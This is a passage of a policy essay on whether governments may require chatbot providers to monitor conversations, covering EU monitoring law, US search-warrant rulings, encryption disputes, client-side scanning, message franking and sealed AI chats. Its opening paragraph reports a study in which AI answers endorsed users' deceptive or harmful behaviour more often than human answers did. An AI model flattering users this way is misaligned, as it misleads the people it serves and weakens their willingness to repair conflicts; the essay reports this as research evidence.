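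Some experimental evidence supports restricting flattery. The committee cites a study by Cheng and colleagues in *Science* (2026), which found that AI answers endorsed users' deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49 per cent more often than human answers did. Even one conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility and repair a conflict with another person. Users also came to trust such systems more, so a company that wants people to return has little commercial reason to remove the flattery. But the study concerned conflicts between people and does not show that banning flattery would prevent self-harm.

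The evidence for reminders is weaker. In a 2026 paper that the committee quotes, Fraser and colleagues note that users often know a companion chatbot isn't a person and still respond to it emotionally. Keith Ellison, Minnesota's attorney general, reported that these products seem human "despite in-product reminders", even to some trained engineers. A rule requiring a notice that the chatbot is an AI is among the easiest to enforce without transcripts, but the notice may do little for a lonely teenager who already knows. Restrictions on how the chatbot presents itself could do more, although they might also remove comfort that some users value. Fraser and colleagues found that people often use companion chatbots alongside human relationships, for instance during illness or after a loss.

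## When may a government order companies to monitor?

The California and New York laws give providers reasons to examine children's conversations, but neither orders a general search of them. A government that wanted to order one would face rules that legislators and judges made for social networks, email and banks, mostly before chatbots existed. EU law forbids governments from requiring online intermediaries to monitor everything their users post. In the United States, courts may exclude evidence from a search that the state compelled.

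### The EU's ban on general monitoring

Article 15 of the EU's E-Commerce Directive of 2000 barred member states from imposing a general obligation on intermediaries to monitor the information they carried or stored, or to look actively for signs of illegal activity. An intermediary is a company that transmits or stores what other people provide, such as an internet provider or a social network. Article 8 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online services, repeats the ban. *Beyond Intermediaries* (Marco Bassini and Andrea Palumbo, Verfassungsblog, 2026) explains that intermediaries get special treatment because they lack editorial control. Unlike a newspaper, which chooses what it prints, a social network mostly doesn't choose what its users post, so it isn't liable for their illegal posts unless it fails to act after someone reports them.

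The EU's Court of Justice applied the ban in *SABAM v. Netlog* (2012). SABAM, a Belgian society that collects royalties for composers and authors, wanted the social network Netlog to stop users from sharing works by SABAM's members without permission. Netlog would have had to install a filter that examined all its users' files indefinitely. The Court held that this would be general monitoring, which EU law prohibits. It also found that the filter would upset the balance between copyright and other fundamental rights. Netlog would have had to pay heavily for the filter and process personal data about every user, and the filter might have blocked lawful files, because software can't always distinguish a permitted use from an infringing one.

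A law that made a chatbot provider search every chat for signs of crime would likewise cover everyone, have no end date, and rely on software that makes mistakes. It would also intrude more, since a conversation about an illness or a marriage reveals more than a music file does.

In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland* (2019), the Court allowed a narrower order. Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, an Austrian politician, wanted Facebook to remove a defamatory post about her and any copies. The Court held that a national court may order a host to remove posts identical to one that the national court has found illegal, whoever posts them. The order may also cover posts that convey the same message in slightly different words, as long as it specifies what to look for and the host doesn't have to assess for itself whether each post is legal.

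To find the copies, Facebook's software may have to compare every user's posts with the illegal one. The order limits what the software looks for but not whose posts it examines. The best defence of such an order is that matching a known text reveals almost nothing about posts that don't match. A court could probably order a chatbot provider to block one defamatory sentence about a named person on the same grounds. An order to find users who are planning violence would be much harder to defend, because people can express such a plan in countless ways and the provider would have to interpret what they write.

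### Does the ban cover a chatbot?

Article 8 protects intermediaries, a category that chatbot providers do not fit neatly. The user supplies only the prompt, as Verfassungsblog points out, and the provider's product writes the reply. If that reply counts as the provider's own content, the provider resembles a publisher more than a host. Lorente and Gardhouse nevertheless argue in *Between Search and Platform* (2026) that ChatGPT is a hosting service because it stores users' input at their request.

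Both views could be right, one about users' messages and the other about the chatbot's replies. The ban would then stop a government from ordering a general search of the messages, but not from ordering checks on the replies. This would protect users less than it seems to, because software often needs to read the user's message to judge the reply.

On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine", the first time it had placed a generative AI service under the DSA's strictest rules. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, also by Bassini, notes that the Act classifies search engines as intermediary services. The designation therefore strengthens the case that Article 8 covers ChatGPT, at least when it searches the web.

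The designation's effect on ordinary conversation is less clear. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, a request to name the candidates in a local election should fall under the Act, while a discussion of whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) note in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate ChatGPT's functions. They think the chat function might count as a "related system", in which case OpenAI would have to assess that function's risks too.

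If the designation covers only search, the conversational part of ChatGPT is not subject to the Act's strictest duties, but it may also lose the protection of Article 8. Users would still have some protection against a monitoring order, because the Court in *SABAM* also relied on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which protects personal data whether or not the company holding it is an intermediary. But judges would have to weigh each order against those rights, which is less predictable than a flat ban.

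The EU could settle the question by amending the Act. Tech Policy Press' *How the EU Can Stop AI Chatbots From Aiding Violent Attacks*, written before the designation, proposes a new legal category for chatbots, to which the general obligations on intermediaries and hosts would apply. Legislators could extend the monitoring ban to that category in the same amendment.

### Risk assessments in place of monitoring

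The DSA requires the largest services to examine the risks they create, rather than to carry out general monitoring. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing the spread of illegal content and risks to minors, users' physical and mental well-being, fundamental rights, elections and public security (European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Independent auditors must check its compliance every year (Burges Salmon's *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*). Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual revenue. These duties have not started, so nobody has yet audited ChatGPT under the Act.

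Outside researchers whom regulators have vetted can request data to study systemic risks and judge whether a company's countermeasures work. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group, is using this right to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers can obtain only what is publicly accessible on the service. This includes many posts on social networks but few chatbot conversations, so research on how ChatGPT affects its users will depend mostly on vetted access, and regulators will have to decide whether a request for chats is worth the intrusion.

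These duties resemble the design mandates in California's Adam's Law, but they can still lead to monitoring. In Il Sole 24 Ore, Bassini expects the Commission to be able to require in-app measures to protect users' well-being, possibly including emergency mechanisms for cases of immediate danger. Software would have to detect those cases. A company facing a fine of 6 per cent of its revenue may also decide to scan conversations without an order, and Article 8 doesn't stop it because the ban restrains only governments. The Commission could reduce this pressure by accepting other measures, such as limits on session length, as evidence that a provider has dealt with a risk.

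### Private messages in Canada

Canada's earlier online harms bill, C-63, would have limited monitoring in two ways. Section 6 excluded private messaging features from the duties on social media companies. Under section 7, operators did not have to search proactively for harmful content, with a narrow exception for material that sexually victimises children. The bill lapsed in 2025.

In early 2026, after reports that Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, might press companies such as OpenAI to report dangerous chats to the police more often, some people suggested extending the old bill, C-63, to chatbots. Michael Geist's *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI Chatbots* replied that the government had included both limits deliberately. In 2021 the government had consulted on a plan that included proactive monitoring and rapid reports to the police, and critics warned that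 companies would watch lawful speech and report too much of it. The justice department later relied on the two limits when it argued that C-63 respected Canadians' constitutional rights. Geist therefore thought that applying the bill to chatbots would undo the safeguards that had made it acceptable. The current bill, C-34, has no private-messaging exception for chatbots, and the statement on its constitutionality tabled in the House of Commons in October lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights it may affect.

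Geist finds it difficult to see a difference between typing something to a chatbot and putting similar words in a search query, a text message or an email. His argument depends on this comparison, which is convincing for the user's own words. A message to ChatGPT has no audience, so it can't spread the way a public post can, and that spread was the main danger C-63 addressed. The provider is technically able to read the message, but an ordinary email service can also read what is on its servers.

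The comparison fits the chatbot's replies less well. A phone company doesn't write the text messages it carries, but OpenAI's product writes every reply, and a reply can encourage a user to go ahead with a plan. This difference justifies rules on what the chatbot says. It gives weaker support to the proposal Geist was answering, a duty to report users to the police, because such a report is mainly about what the user wrote.

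The strongest argument for a duty to report would also let the government order searches of private notes in online storage accounts. The argument is that a friend who receives an alarming text can call for help, while nobody sees an alarming chat unless the provider looks. The same is true of a private note stored online. Geist would begin with a law that makes companies disclose their safety policies and how they enforce them. The public would then know when companies contact the police, and companies wouldn't have to search for more cases.

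### Reporting without searching in the United States

Under section 2258A of title 18 of the US Code, an online provider that learns of child sexual abuse images on its service must report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes reports to the police. The law does not require providers to look for such images, but many do so voluntarily, often by hash-matching users' files against known images.

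This arrangement exists because of the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which forbids unreasonable searches by the government but doesn't restrain private companies. If a company searches its users' files on its own initiative and gives what it finds to the police, prosecutors can normally use it. Lawyers call this the private search doctrine. But if the government requires the search, or encourages it strongly enough, a court may treat the company as the government's agent. The search then generally needs a warrant, and without one a judge may exclude the evidence. A law that forces companies to search could therefore make some offenders harder to convict.

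*United States v. Ackerman* (2016) shows why it matters who does the searching. AOL's software recognised one of four images attached to a user's email, and the company forwarded the email to NCMEC without opening it. An NCMEC analyst opened it and viewed all four. A federal appeals court, in an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, held that NCMEC was a government body or at least acted as the government's agent. It also held that the private search doctrine did not cover the analyst's search, because the analyst had searched further than AOL.

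In *United States v. Rosenow* (2022), another appeals court held that section 2258A had not turned searches by Yahoo and Facebook into government searches, because "mandated reporting is different than mandated searching" and companies remained free not to search. *Balancing Safety and Privacy* (De Mello Barreto, 2025), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, quotes this passage in discussing how the state might regulate the misuse of AI.

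A detection duty for chatbots would take away providers' freedom to choose whether to scan. If a state made providers scan conversations for threats and a provider reported a user to the police, the user's lawyer could argue that the state had compelled the search and that the messages were inadmissible. The argument would matter less under California's SB 243, because a message about suicide leads to a helpline notice and rarely to a criminal trial.

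De Mello Barreto acknowledges that if companies only have to report what they find, they may decide not to look, or may adopt technology that prevents them from looking, such as running the model on the user's own device. Federal communications law already lets providers monitor in several circumstances, including with users' consent, and disclose messages in an emergency that threatens someone's life. It is less certain how that law classifies AI providers. Stanford CIS infers from a warrant application that the federal government puts OpenAI in at least one of the statute's two categories of provider, but adds that the agent may have copied the wording from a template for email.

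### The example of bank records

American banks have much heavier duties. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 made them keep records of customers' identities and transactions, and report transactions above certain amounts. The Supreme Court upheld the Act in *California Bankers Association v. Shultz* (1974). According to de Mello Barreto, three things counted in the Act's favour: the government could not obtain the banks' records without legal process, the duties covered specific categories of transaction, and the records had a clear connection to law enforcement.

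De Mello Barreto suggests that a similar law could cover attempts to use AI for catastrophic harm, such as building a biological weapon or hacking critical infrastructure. Reports would go to a central body, because a user banned by one provider can move to another. Automated systems would scan only for defined signs of these dangers. The law could forbid providers from handing over unflagged conversations in bulk and require them to delete the collected data after a fixed time, unless a warrant preserved it. It could also bar the police from using the data for any other purpose, even if they found evidence of a different crime. An independent board would check that the monitoring did not expand, and users could sue over improper access.

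These limits would protect users considerably once the software flagged a message, but it would still have to examine everyone's messages. Banks are a poor model here because a bank can tell that a cash deposit exceeds $10,000 without knowing anything about the customer's life, whereas an AI provider has to interpret what a user wrote to tell whether a question about a virus is dangerous. De Mello Barreto accepts that chats expose "intimate thoughts and personal relationships" in a way that bank records don't, and that courts may therefore find blanket monitoring constitutionally suspect.

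The case for the proposal rests on the scale of the harm, since a single engineered pandemic could kill millions of people. A society might reasonably accept a scan for that purpose and reject one for drug offences or copyright infringement. Some providers already scan for such requests under their own rules, and a statute could add deletion dates and a right to sue that users now lack. The danger is that a later legislature adds offences to the list, as can happen with any monitoring software already in place. An oversight board can report such an expansion but can't stop legislators from voting for it.

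### Carpenter and Chatrie

Two years after *Shultz*, the Supreme Court made the Bank Secrecy Act more intrusive by holding in *United States v. Miller* that bank customers had no constitutional protection for their banks' records. The police could therefore obtain records that the Act had made banks keep, without a search warrant. *Miller* is one of two sources of the third-party doctrine, under which people may lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. If the doctrine applied fully to chatbots, a law that made providers store conversations would also let the police obtain those conversations without a warrant. But the Court has narrowed the doctrine since 2018.

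| Decision | What the police obtained | Protected by the Fourth Amendment? |
|---|---|---|
| *United States v. Miller* (1976) | Cheques and deposit slips from a bank | No |
| *Smith v. Maryland* (1979) | Numbers dialled from a home telephone | No |
| *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) | Seven days of a phone's location, from mobile masts | Yes |
| *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) | About two hours of a phone's location, from Google | Yes |

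The US Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States* on 29 June 2026. The case arose from a robbery at a credit union in Virginia. The police had no suspect, so they obtained a "geofence" warrant, which made Google search for every phone within 150 metres of the building around the time of the crime. Google first supplied anonymised locations for 19 devices. The police narrowed the list to nine, received more location data for those devices, and then asked for names. Google named three users, including Okello Chatrie.

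The US Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that the police had conducted a search. The government argued that Chatrie had chosen to switch on Location History, the Google feature that recorded his movements. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the majority, replied that almost everything people do on a smartphone requires them to opt in to something, and that they don't give up their privacy "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do". The Court also described Location History as a kind of personal journal that users consult and can edit. It compared it to emails, documents, photographs and calendars, which a user "reasonably views as his own" even when they are on Google's servers.

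A stored chat fits this description well. Users reread, search and delete their conversations, and many confide things they would otherwise write in a journal. In 2025 de Mello Barreto thought the weakest point in the case for protecting chats was that people type their questions deliberately, while a phone reveals its location automatically. *Chatrie* has removed much of that difficulty, because the Court protected data from a feature that users deliberately switch on.

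But the Court ruled only on location data. Justice Samuel Alito warned in dissent that the majority's reasoning could extend to a person's Google search history, which in his view still falls under the third-party doctrine. The lawyer Fallon notes that Pennsylvania's highest court had held in *Commonwealth v. Kurtz* (2025) that users generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in their Google searches. Some chatbot conversations are short questions much like search queries, but a month of messages about a divorce is more like a diary. A court that protected only the second kind would have to judge how personal each conversation is. Kagan rejects that sort of inquiry in her opinion, writing that whether something is a search "does not depend on what it finds".

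Commentators disagree about how much of the third-party doctrine is left. Matthew Tokson, in Dorf on Law's *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision* (2026), considers it "on life support" and expects the ruling to cover much of what people do online. WilmerHale's *The Fourth Amendment Moves to the Cloud* (2026) is more cautious, since *Miller* and *Smith* remain good law. TeachPrivacy, a privacy-law blog, objects that bank accounts and telephones were also indispensable to daily life when the Court refused to protect their records. If that criticism is right, it is safer to argue that chats deserve protection because they are users' own papers than because people can't avoid using chatbots.

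WilmerHale points out that federal law already requires a warrant for stored content such as emails. A constitutional rule would be more secure, because Congress could not repeal it. But it would restrict only the government, so it would not have kept twenty million ChatGPT conversations from the New York Times. Judge Stein's remark in that case that users had "voluntarily disclosed" their chats is still in tension with *Chatrie*.

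### Warrants for everyone who typed a prompt

Under *Chatrie*, the police need a valid warrant for location data, but the Court left it to the appeals court to decide whether a warrant can be valid when they have no suspect yet. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor, would have held that the later steps in Chatrie's case were unlawful because the police chose which users to investigate further without going back to a judge. Chatrie may still lose, since courts can admit evidence that officers obtained in good faith under a defective warrant.

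The answer will affect reverse prompt warrants, which seek everyone who typed a particular prompt. The first known federal warrant for OpenAI's user data, which Forbes reported in October 2025, also started from prompts but was much narrower. The administrator of several websites that carried child abuse images had told an undercover agent about his conversations with ChatGPT. The agent used the warrant to ask OpenAI whose account two distinctive prompts and their long replies came from. Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Eight (or so) Questions to Ask about the ChatGPT Warrant*, considers this warrant properly limited because it sought one person whom the police already had good reason to suspect, and a false match was very unlikely.

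A common prompt would give a different result. Suppose the police want to know who asked ChatGPT how to remove blood from a carpet in the week of a murder, and 4,000 people did. Even if the murderer is among them, each person has only a 1 in 4,000 chance of being the murderer. A judge may issue a warrant only if there is a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence of a crime. The government argued in *Chatrie* that the police needed only good reason to believe that Google held information that would help solve the crime. That test would allow this warrant, since OpenAI's records probably contain the murderer's question. If the police instead need good reason to suspect each person whose chats they see, the warrant fails, because a 1 in 4,000 chance is far too low.

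People phrase the same question in many ways, so a search for an exact sentence would miss most people who asked it. A search by meaning would find more of them, but it would also find people with innocent reasons for asking, such as crime writers and people with nosebleeds. Either way, the provider has to search all its users' stored conversations on the government's behalf. For those users, this resembles a one-off version of the general monitoring that EU law forbids.

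The EFF gives "how to get abortion pills" and "how to protect myself at a protest" as examples of prompts that reveal sensitive matters. A warrant for everyone who typed one of these could expose thousands of people who had broken no law, and in some states it could lead to prosecution. The EFF wants AI companies to promise to fight bulk orders in court, warn users before complying, and publish the number of orders they receive. OpenAI's policy in October 2025 required a request to "unambiguously identify" the accounts it concerned, and Pfefferkorn asks how the company would apply that to a prompt that matches many accounts. Government requests were still few, with 71 in the second half of 2024, but that was about twice as many as in the first half.

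In July 2025 Google moved users' Location History from its own servers to their devices, and it says it can no longer answer geofence warrants. Tokson points out that this also deprived the police of a tool they could have used lawfully. OpenAI would find it harder to do the same, because a phone can't run ChatGPT's model.

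## What do the disputes over encryption show?

Google stopped answering geofence warrants by giving up its own copy of the data. Messaging services such as WhatsApp and Signal had done something similar years earlier with end-to-end encryption, which lets only the people in a conversation read its messages. The company can't read the messages it carries, so it can't search them, hand them to a court or lose them in a breach. Police forces and child-protection bodies object that the company also can't detect crimes in them.

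### What investigators lose

NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* counts 21.3 million reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in 2025, containing 61.8 million images, videos and other files. Companies sent all but about 170,000 of the reports. NCMEC marked more than 53,000 as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. About 1.4 million concerned online enticement, in which someone contacts a child over the internet to commit a sexual offence or abduction. NCMEC knows of at least three dozen teenage boys in the United States who killed themselves after blackmailers obtained sexual images of them and demanded money.

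European police depend on these reports too. Europol, the EU's police agency, processed 1.1 million of them for 24 countries in 2025, according to Manaud's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations*.

Reports have fallen sharply twice when companies stopped searching. In December 2020 EU privacy rules began to cover messaging services, which left voluntary scanning without a legal basis. Reports for EU countries fell by about 58 per cent, according to NCMEC's *Driving Advocacy with Data & Insights*, before an exemption made scanning lawful again. The second fall came after Facebook began introducing end-to-end encryption in December 2023. NCMEC counted 36.2 million incidents in 2023 and 29.2 million in 2024, after adjusting for a change in how companies group their reports. It told a US Senate committee that Facebook's encryption was the "likeliest factor" in the fall (NZ Herald).

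IBTimes UK reports that Meta, Facebook's owner, accounted for 6.9 million of that fall of 7 million. According to a court filing, an internal Meta document had estimated that the company would have been unable to give the police data on its own initiative in 600 child exploitation cases, 1,454 sextortion cases, 152 terrorism cases and 9 threatened school shootings.

There is no reason to think abuse fell nearly as much as the reports did, so investigators lost leads. It is much harder to say how many children they would have rescued. More than half of the images that companies reported in 2025 were duplicates, as were 72 per cent of the videos. Over 1.1 million of the year's reports came from Amazon's checks of AI training data and contained nothing that could identify an offender or a victim. But duplicates still matter to the people in them. One child's images have circulated for 20 years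 and appeared more than 1.4 million times in the files NCMEC receives.

### Apple's plan to scan on the phone

Client-side scanning is an attempt to keep the encryption and still find the crimes. Software checks content on the user's own device before encrypting it. In August 2021 Apple announced a system of this kind for photos on their way to iCloud, its online storage service:

1. Each iPhone would hold a disguised list of digital fingerprints of known abuse images, drawn from child-protection organisations in at least two countries.
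2. Before uploading a photo, the phone would compute its fingerprint with a program called NeuralHash, designed to give the same result if someone resized or compressed the picture.
3. The phone would attach an encrypted voucher that recorded whether the photo matched. Apple could not read the result for a single photo.
4. Once an account had about 30 matches, Apple could open the vouchers for the matching photos. Its staff would look at them and report real abuse images to NCMEC.

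Apple estimated that the system would wrongly flag fewer than one account in a trillion per year. Within two weeks, researchers had extracted a version of NeuralHash from Apple's software and produced pairs of different images with the same fingerprint. Apple replied that the final version would differ and that a second check on its servers would catch such false matches. Apple paused the plan in September 2021 and abandoned it in December 2022.

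Abelson, Anderson, Bellovin and colleagues, fourteen specialists in cryptography and security, set out the technical case against such systems in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). One objection is that every phone carries the matching software, so attackers can study it and learn to alter an illegal image until it no longer matches, or to craft a harmless one that does and send it to an enemy. Users can't check what the software is looking for, because a list of fingerprints doesn't reveal the pictures behind it. A government could add a banned political cartoon to the list, or extend the search from photos bound for the cloud to everything on the phone, and either change would need little new technology. They also reject the idea that scanning on the device is targeted. As *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning* (2026) summarises their view, they regard it as bulk interception spread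 across every device.

Child-protection bodies dispute parts of this criticism. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *EU academic letter response* answers a later group of academics who wrote that client-side scanning acts like spyware and gives attackers easy access to a device. The response calls their claim "completely false and misleading" and points out that Apple already scans on the device for sensitive photos.

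Apple's Communication Safety feature helps show why people objected to the company's 2021 plan. The feature looks for nudity in pictures that children send or receive, and it warns the child without reporting anything to Apple. A reader quoted by Tsai (2025), in *EU Council Approves New “Chat Control” Mandate*, contrasts this with scanning meant to catch adults who share abuse material. Both kinds of software examine private pictures on a phone, but only the second reports the phone's owner. A chatbot that displays a helpline number and does not store the message is closer to Communication Safety, while one that reports users to the police is closer to the plan Apple dropped.

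Apple's system also had an easier task than most detection duties would require. It looked for copies of known images, a method that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, calls effective and privacy-preserving. Finding new images requires software that can identify what a picture shows. More than 500 scientists wrote in September 2025 that no machine-learning algorithm can do this "without committing a large number of errors" (quoted by Breyer, in *‘Danger to Democracy’*). Searching chats for suicidal or violent intent poses the same difficulty, so the good record of image matching is little evidence of how well such a search would work.

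### The European Union

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a permanent law on child abuse material. The proposal, which its opponents call "Chat Control", would have allowed orders to scan encrypted messages. By December 2025 both the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the governments, opposed requiring client-side scanning in encrypted services, according to the Global Encryption Coalition's *GEC Steering Committee Statement on Council of the EU Position*.

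Most of the argument since then has been about voluntary scanning. The EU's temporary exemption for it lapsed on 3 April 2026, when the institutions failed to agree on an extension. A new exemption, the European Parliament and Council's *temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), followed in July and lasts until 3 April 2028. It excludes communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". The words "will be" mean that it also doesn't cover scanning a message on the phone just before encryption.

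For unencrypted messages, the regulation allows software to scan text only if it can detect patterns that suggest abuse and cannot "deduce the substance" of the message. A person must confirm any new image or suspected grooming before the provider reports it. The provider may keep the data for 12 months at most and must publish its error rates. These limits would be sensible for chatbots too, except the ban on deducing substance, because software can hardly recognise a plan to commit suicide without working out what the message means. The regulation probably doesn't currently apply to chatbots, since it covers *interpersonal* communications and a chatbot is not a person.

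As of 1 December 2026, the negotiators had provisionally left encrypted content out of the permanent law. At least nine governments wanted to let providers search for known images, new images and grooming. The Parliament wanted to limit searches to known images and specific users, with approval in advance. The next day, Reuter (2026) reported in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* on a leaked proposal from Ireland, which chaired the Council, to drop the explicit protection of encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association warned that this could permit client-side scanning. The negotiators were due to finish on 8 December, but as of 5 December a deal was far from certain.

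That week, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) told the Irish government that children's safety was at risk without a prompt agreement (O'Keeffe (2026), in *Child abuse campaigners call on Ireland to finalise EU law*), while nearly 600 scientists urged the EU to give up indiscriminate scanning (Breyer (2026), in *EU Governments to Greenlight Chat Control 2.0 Mass Scanning mandate*). The IWF's *Joint Statement Calling for a Durable Legal Framework to Protect Children* (2026), issued in April with technology companies and trade bodies, argues that privacy and child protection are both legitimate rights and that a well-designed law can honour both. Stefan von Raumer, the Bar Association's president, replies in Reuter's article that mass surveillance without suspicion doesn't become lawful just because it is voluntary for the provider. The user has not volunteered, and his objection applies equally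 to the scanning that chatbot companies do under their own policies.

### Britain and Canada

British law already lets the regulator, Ofcom, require scanning. Under section 121 of the Online Safety Act 2023, Ofcom can order a service to use accredited technology to find terrorist or child abuse content. For child abuse content, it can also order the service to use its "best endeavours" to develop or obtain such technology (A&O Shearman's *Ofcom publishes article detailing its 2026 priorities for online safety*). According to Ofcom's *Technology accreditation feasibility study report*, an accreditation scheme with minimum standards of accuracy must first be set up.

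Ofcom sent the government its advice on those standards in May 2026, two and a half years after the Act became law. It favoured accreditation by audit and rejected compulsory independent testing, according to MLex's *UK regulator sets out standards for online child abuse, terrorism detection tools* (2026). Britain's National Crime Agency had asked for test data with a stated ratio of harmless to illegal content (Ofcom's *Summary of consultation responses*). The request is well founded because the share of alarms that are false depends on how rare illegal content is. Other respondents warned that attackers might reconstruct abuse images from their digital fingerprints.

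The British law leaves the main dispute unsettled because Parliament gave Ofcom the power to require technology without establishing that any technology can scan encrypted messages safely. The power covers search services and services on which users share content with one another. A chatbot that only answers its own user does not clearly belong to either group.

Canada's Bill C-22 concerns access by the police and intelligence agencies. The Senate passed it on 3 December 2026 by 58 votes to 6, with amendments, so it must return to the House of Commons before it can become law. Senator Yuen Pau Woo had proposed preventing the bill's part on technical assistance from being used to make providers decrypt information or weaken "any electronic protection", including end-to-end encryption, but the Senate rejected this by 49 votes to 13.

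Senator Tony Dean argued that the amendment would erode powers the police had sought for over two decades, and that it was unnecessary because the bill does not touch end-to-end encryption. *I Obviously Believe It Can* (Geist, 2026) recounts that Senator Paula Simons asked how both claims could be true. Perhaps they could, because "any electronic protection" covers much more than end-to-end encryption, so the amendment could have been unnecessary for end-to-end encrypted messages while limiting police powers elsewhere. That would be a reason to narrow the amendment, but the Senate passed the bill with no such safeguard. Signal has told committees of both houses that it would leave Canada rather than compromise its service.

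The bill broadly defines an electronic service as one that involves creating, storing, processing or transmitting information, and officials acknowledged that this could include AI services (Geist (2026), in *Surveillance By Design*). The responsible minister can issue orders to any provider of such a service. Most chatbot companies have no end-to-end encryption to break, since they already hold readable text. An order to weaken a protection would most affect the few AI services built so that the provider can't read users' conversations.

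### Reporting an encrypted message

Scanning is not the only way to find abuse in encrypted messages, because the recipient can read them and may complain. But the company can't compare the complaint with its own copy, so it needs some protection against forged reports. Facebook introduced a solution in 2016, called message franking. Suppose Ana sends Ben a threat, *m*:

1. Ana's app chooses a random key *k* and computes a tag, *t* = H(*k*, *m*), where H is a one-way function. Without *k*, the tag reveals nothing about the message. Ana also can't find another message and key that produce the same tag.
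2. The app encrypts *m* and *k* together for Ben and sends the result to Facebook along with *t*.
3. Facebook can't read the message. It uses a secret key of its own to compute a stamp over the tag, the two users' names and the time, and passes everything to Ben.
4. Ben's app decrypts *m* and *k* and checks that they produce *t*. If they don't, it discards the message, so Ana can't send Ben anything that he would be unable to report.
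5. If Ben complains, his app sends Facebook *m*, *k*, *t* and the stamp. Facebook recomputes the tag and the stamp. If both match, Ana sent exactly those words to Ben at that time.

Facebook learns nothing about the content of messages that nobody reports. But the method is easy to get wrong. In *Fast Message Franking* (2018), Dodis and colleagues showed that a sender in Facebook's encrypted chats could craft an attachment that the recipient could see but not report. Facebook then fixed the flaw.

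Franking works well against threats and harassment, and against grooming if the child or a parent recognises it. It doesn't help when everyone in the conversation wants to keep it secret, as when two offenders exchange images. Child-protection bodies therefore regard user reports as an addition to scanning, not a substitute for it.

### A franked chatbot

A user who reports an ordinary chatbot to its provider doesn't need franking, because the provider has the log. But a regulator who receives a screenshot from a user can't tell whether it is genuine, and has to ask the provider for its copy. This is one reason for providers to keep everybody's chats.

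A provider could instead give each user the proof. Its server would digitally sign every exchange, and the user's app would store the signature with the chat. A regulator could check the signature with the provider's public key, much as a browser checks that a bank's website is genuine. The provider could then delete its own copy and still be unable to deny what its chatbot wrote.

The signature would have to cover the user's instructions and any stored memories the model received, as well as the reply. Otherwise, a user could tell the chatbot to play a cruel character and then report only its cruel replies. If each signature also covered a fingerprint of the previous exchange, a regulator could see that the user had left something out without seeing what it was.

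With this design, anyone could check the public signature, so a thief or an estranged husband who obtained a woman's signed chats could prove that they were real. Facebook's design avoids this risk because only Facebook can check the stamp on a franked message. A provider could reduce the danger by using a signature that only a named regulator can verify. Like complaint portals, signed chats would reveal only the harm that users recognise and choose to report.

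### The chatbot is a party to the conversation

The comparison with messaging is imperfect, as Geist's comparison with email was, because a chatbot company's own system writes every reply, while WhatsApp writes none of the messages it carries between users. Christakis notes that when the old dispute about encryption returns with private AI chats, the provider is also a participant in the conversation.

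Some rules are easier to justify and obey for chatbots than for messaging services. A chatbot company can train its model not to write threats, while a messaging company would have to inspect its users' messages to stop threats from being sent. A chatbot also has to process a message about suicide to answer it, so requiring it to reply with a helpline number doesn't expose the message to anyone new. But a messaging company that responded to the contents of a message would be intruding.

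A company can now build a service in which its model can read a message but its employees can't, so the model's access doesn't by itself entitle staff to read the message.

User reports are also less useful for chatbots than for messaging. The recipient of a message can report its sender, but when a user asks a chatbot to help plan an attack, the only other party is the provider's system. If the company wants to learn of the plan, that system has to flag it.

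### How a sealed chat works

On 13 May 2026 Meta announced Incognito Chat, a mode for its AI assistant on WhatsApp (Chan, *Meta launches WhatsApp 'incognito' mode to address privacy concerns for AI chats*, 2026). Meta promises that nobody, including Meta, can read the conversations, and that "your conversations are not saved" (Reuters, *Meta to launch 'Incognito Chat' for private AI conversations on WhatsApp*, 2026). Apple announced a comparable system, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for AI requests too demanding for an iPhone.

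Ordinary end-to-end encryption would not be enough here, because the model has to read the message and runs on the company's server. These systems therefore treat a sealed part of the server as the other end of the conversation. That part is a secure enclave, whose contents the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. The user's phone needs some way to know that it is talking to a real enclave running the promised software. Remote attestation provides it:

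1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each processor.
2. When the server starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded into the enclave.
3. The enclave creates an encryption key. The processor signs the fingerprint and the public half of this key together.
4. The phone checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip, and compares the fingerprint with a public list of approved versions of the software.
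5. If both are correct, the phone encrypts the message so that only this enclave can open it. The model answers inside the enclave, which encrypts the reply and then erases the conversation.

Both companies also send requests through a relay run by another firm, so that their own servers don't see the user's internet address.

### What the user still has to trust

Attestation proves which software is running but not that the software is harmless. If an approved version secretly copied messages to a log, the fingerprint would still match, so independent experts have to examine the code. Apple publishes its server software for researchers to inspect. Apple also designs the chips, so its users depend on one company for both hardware and software, while Meta uses chips from other manufacturers.

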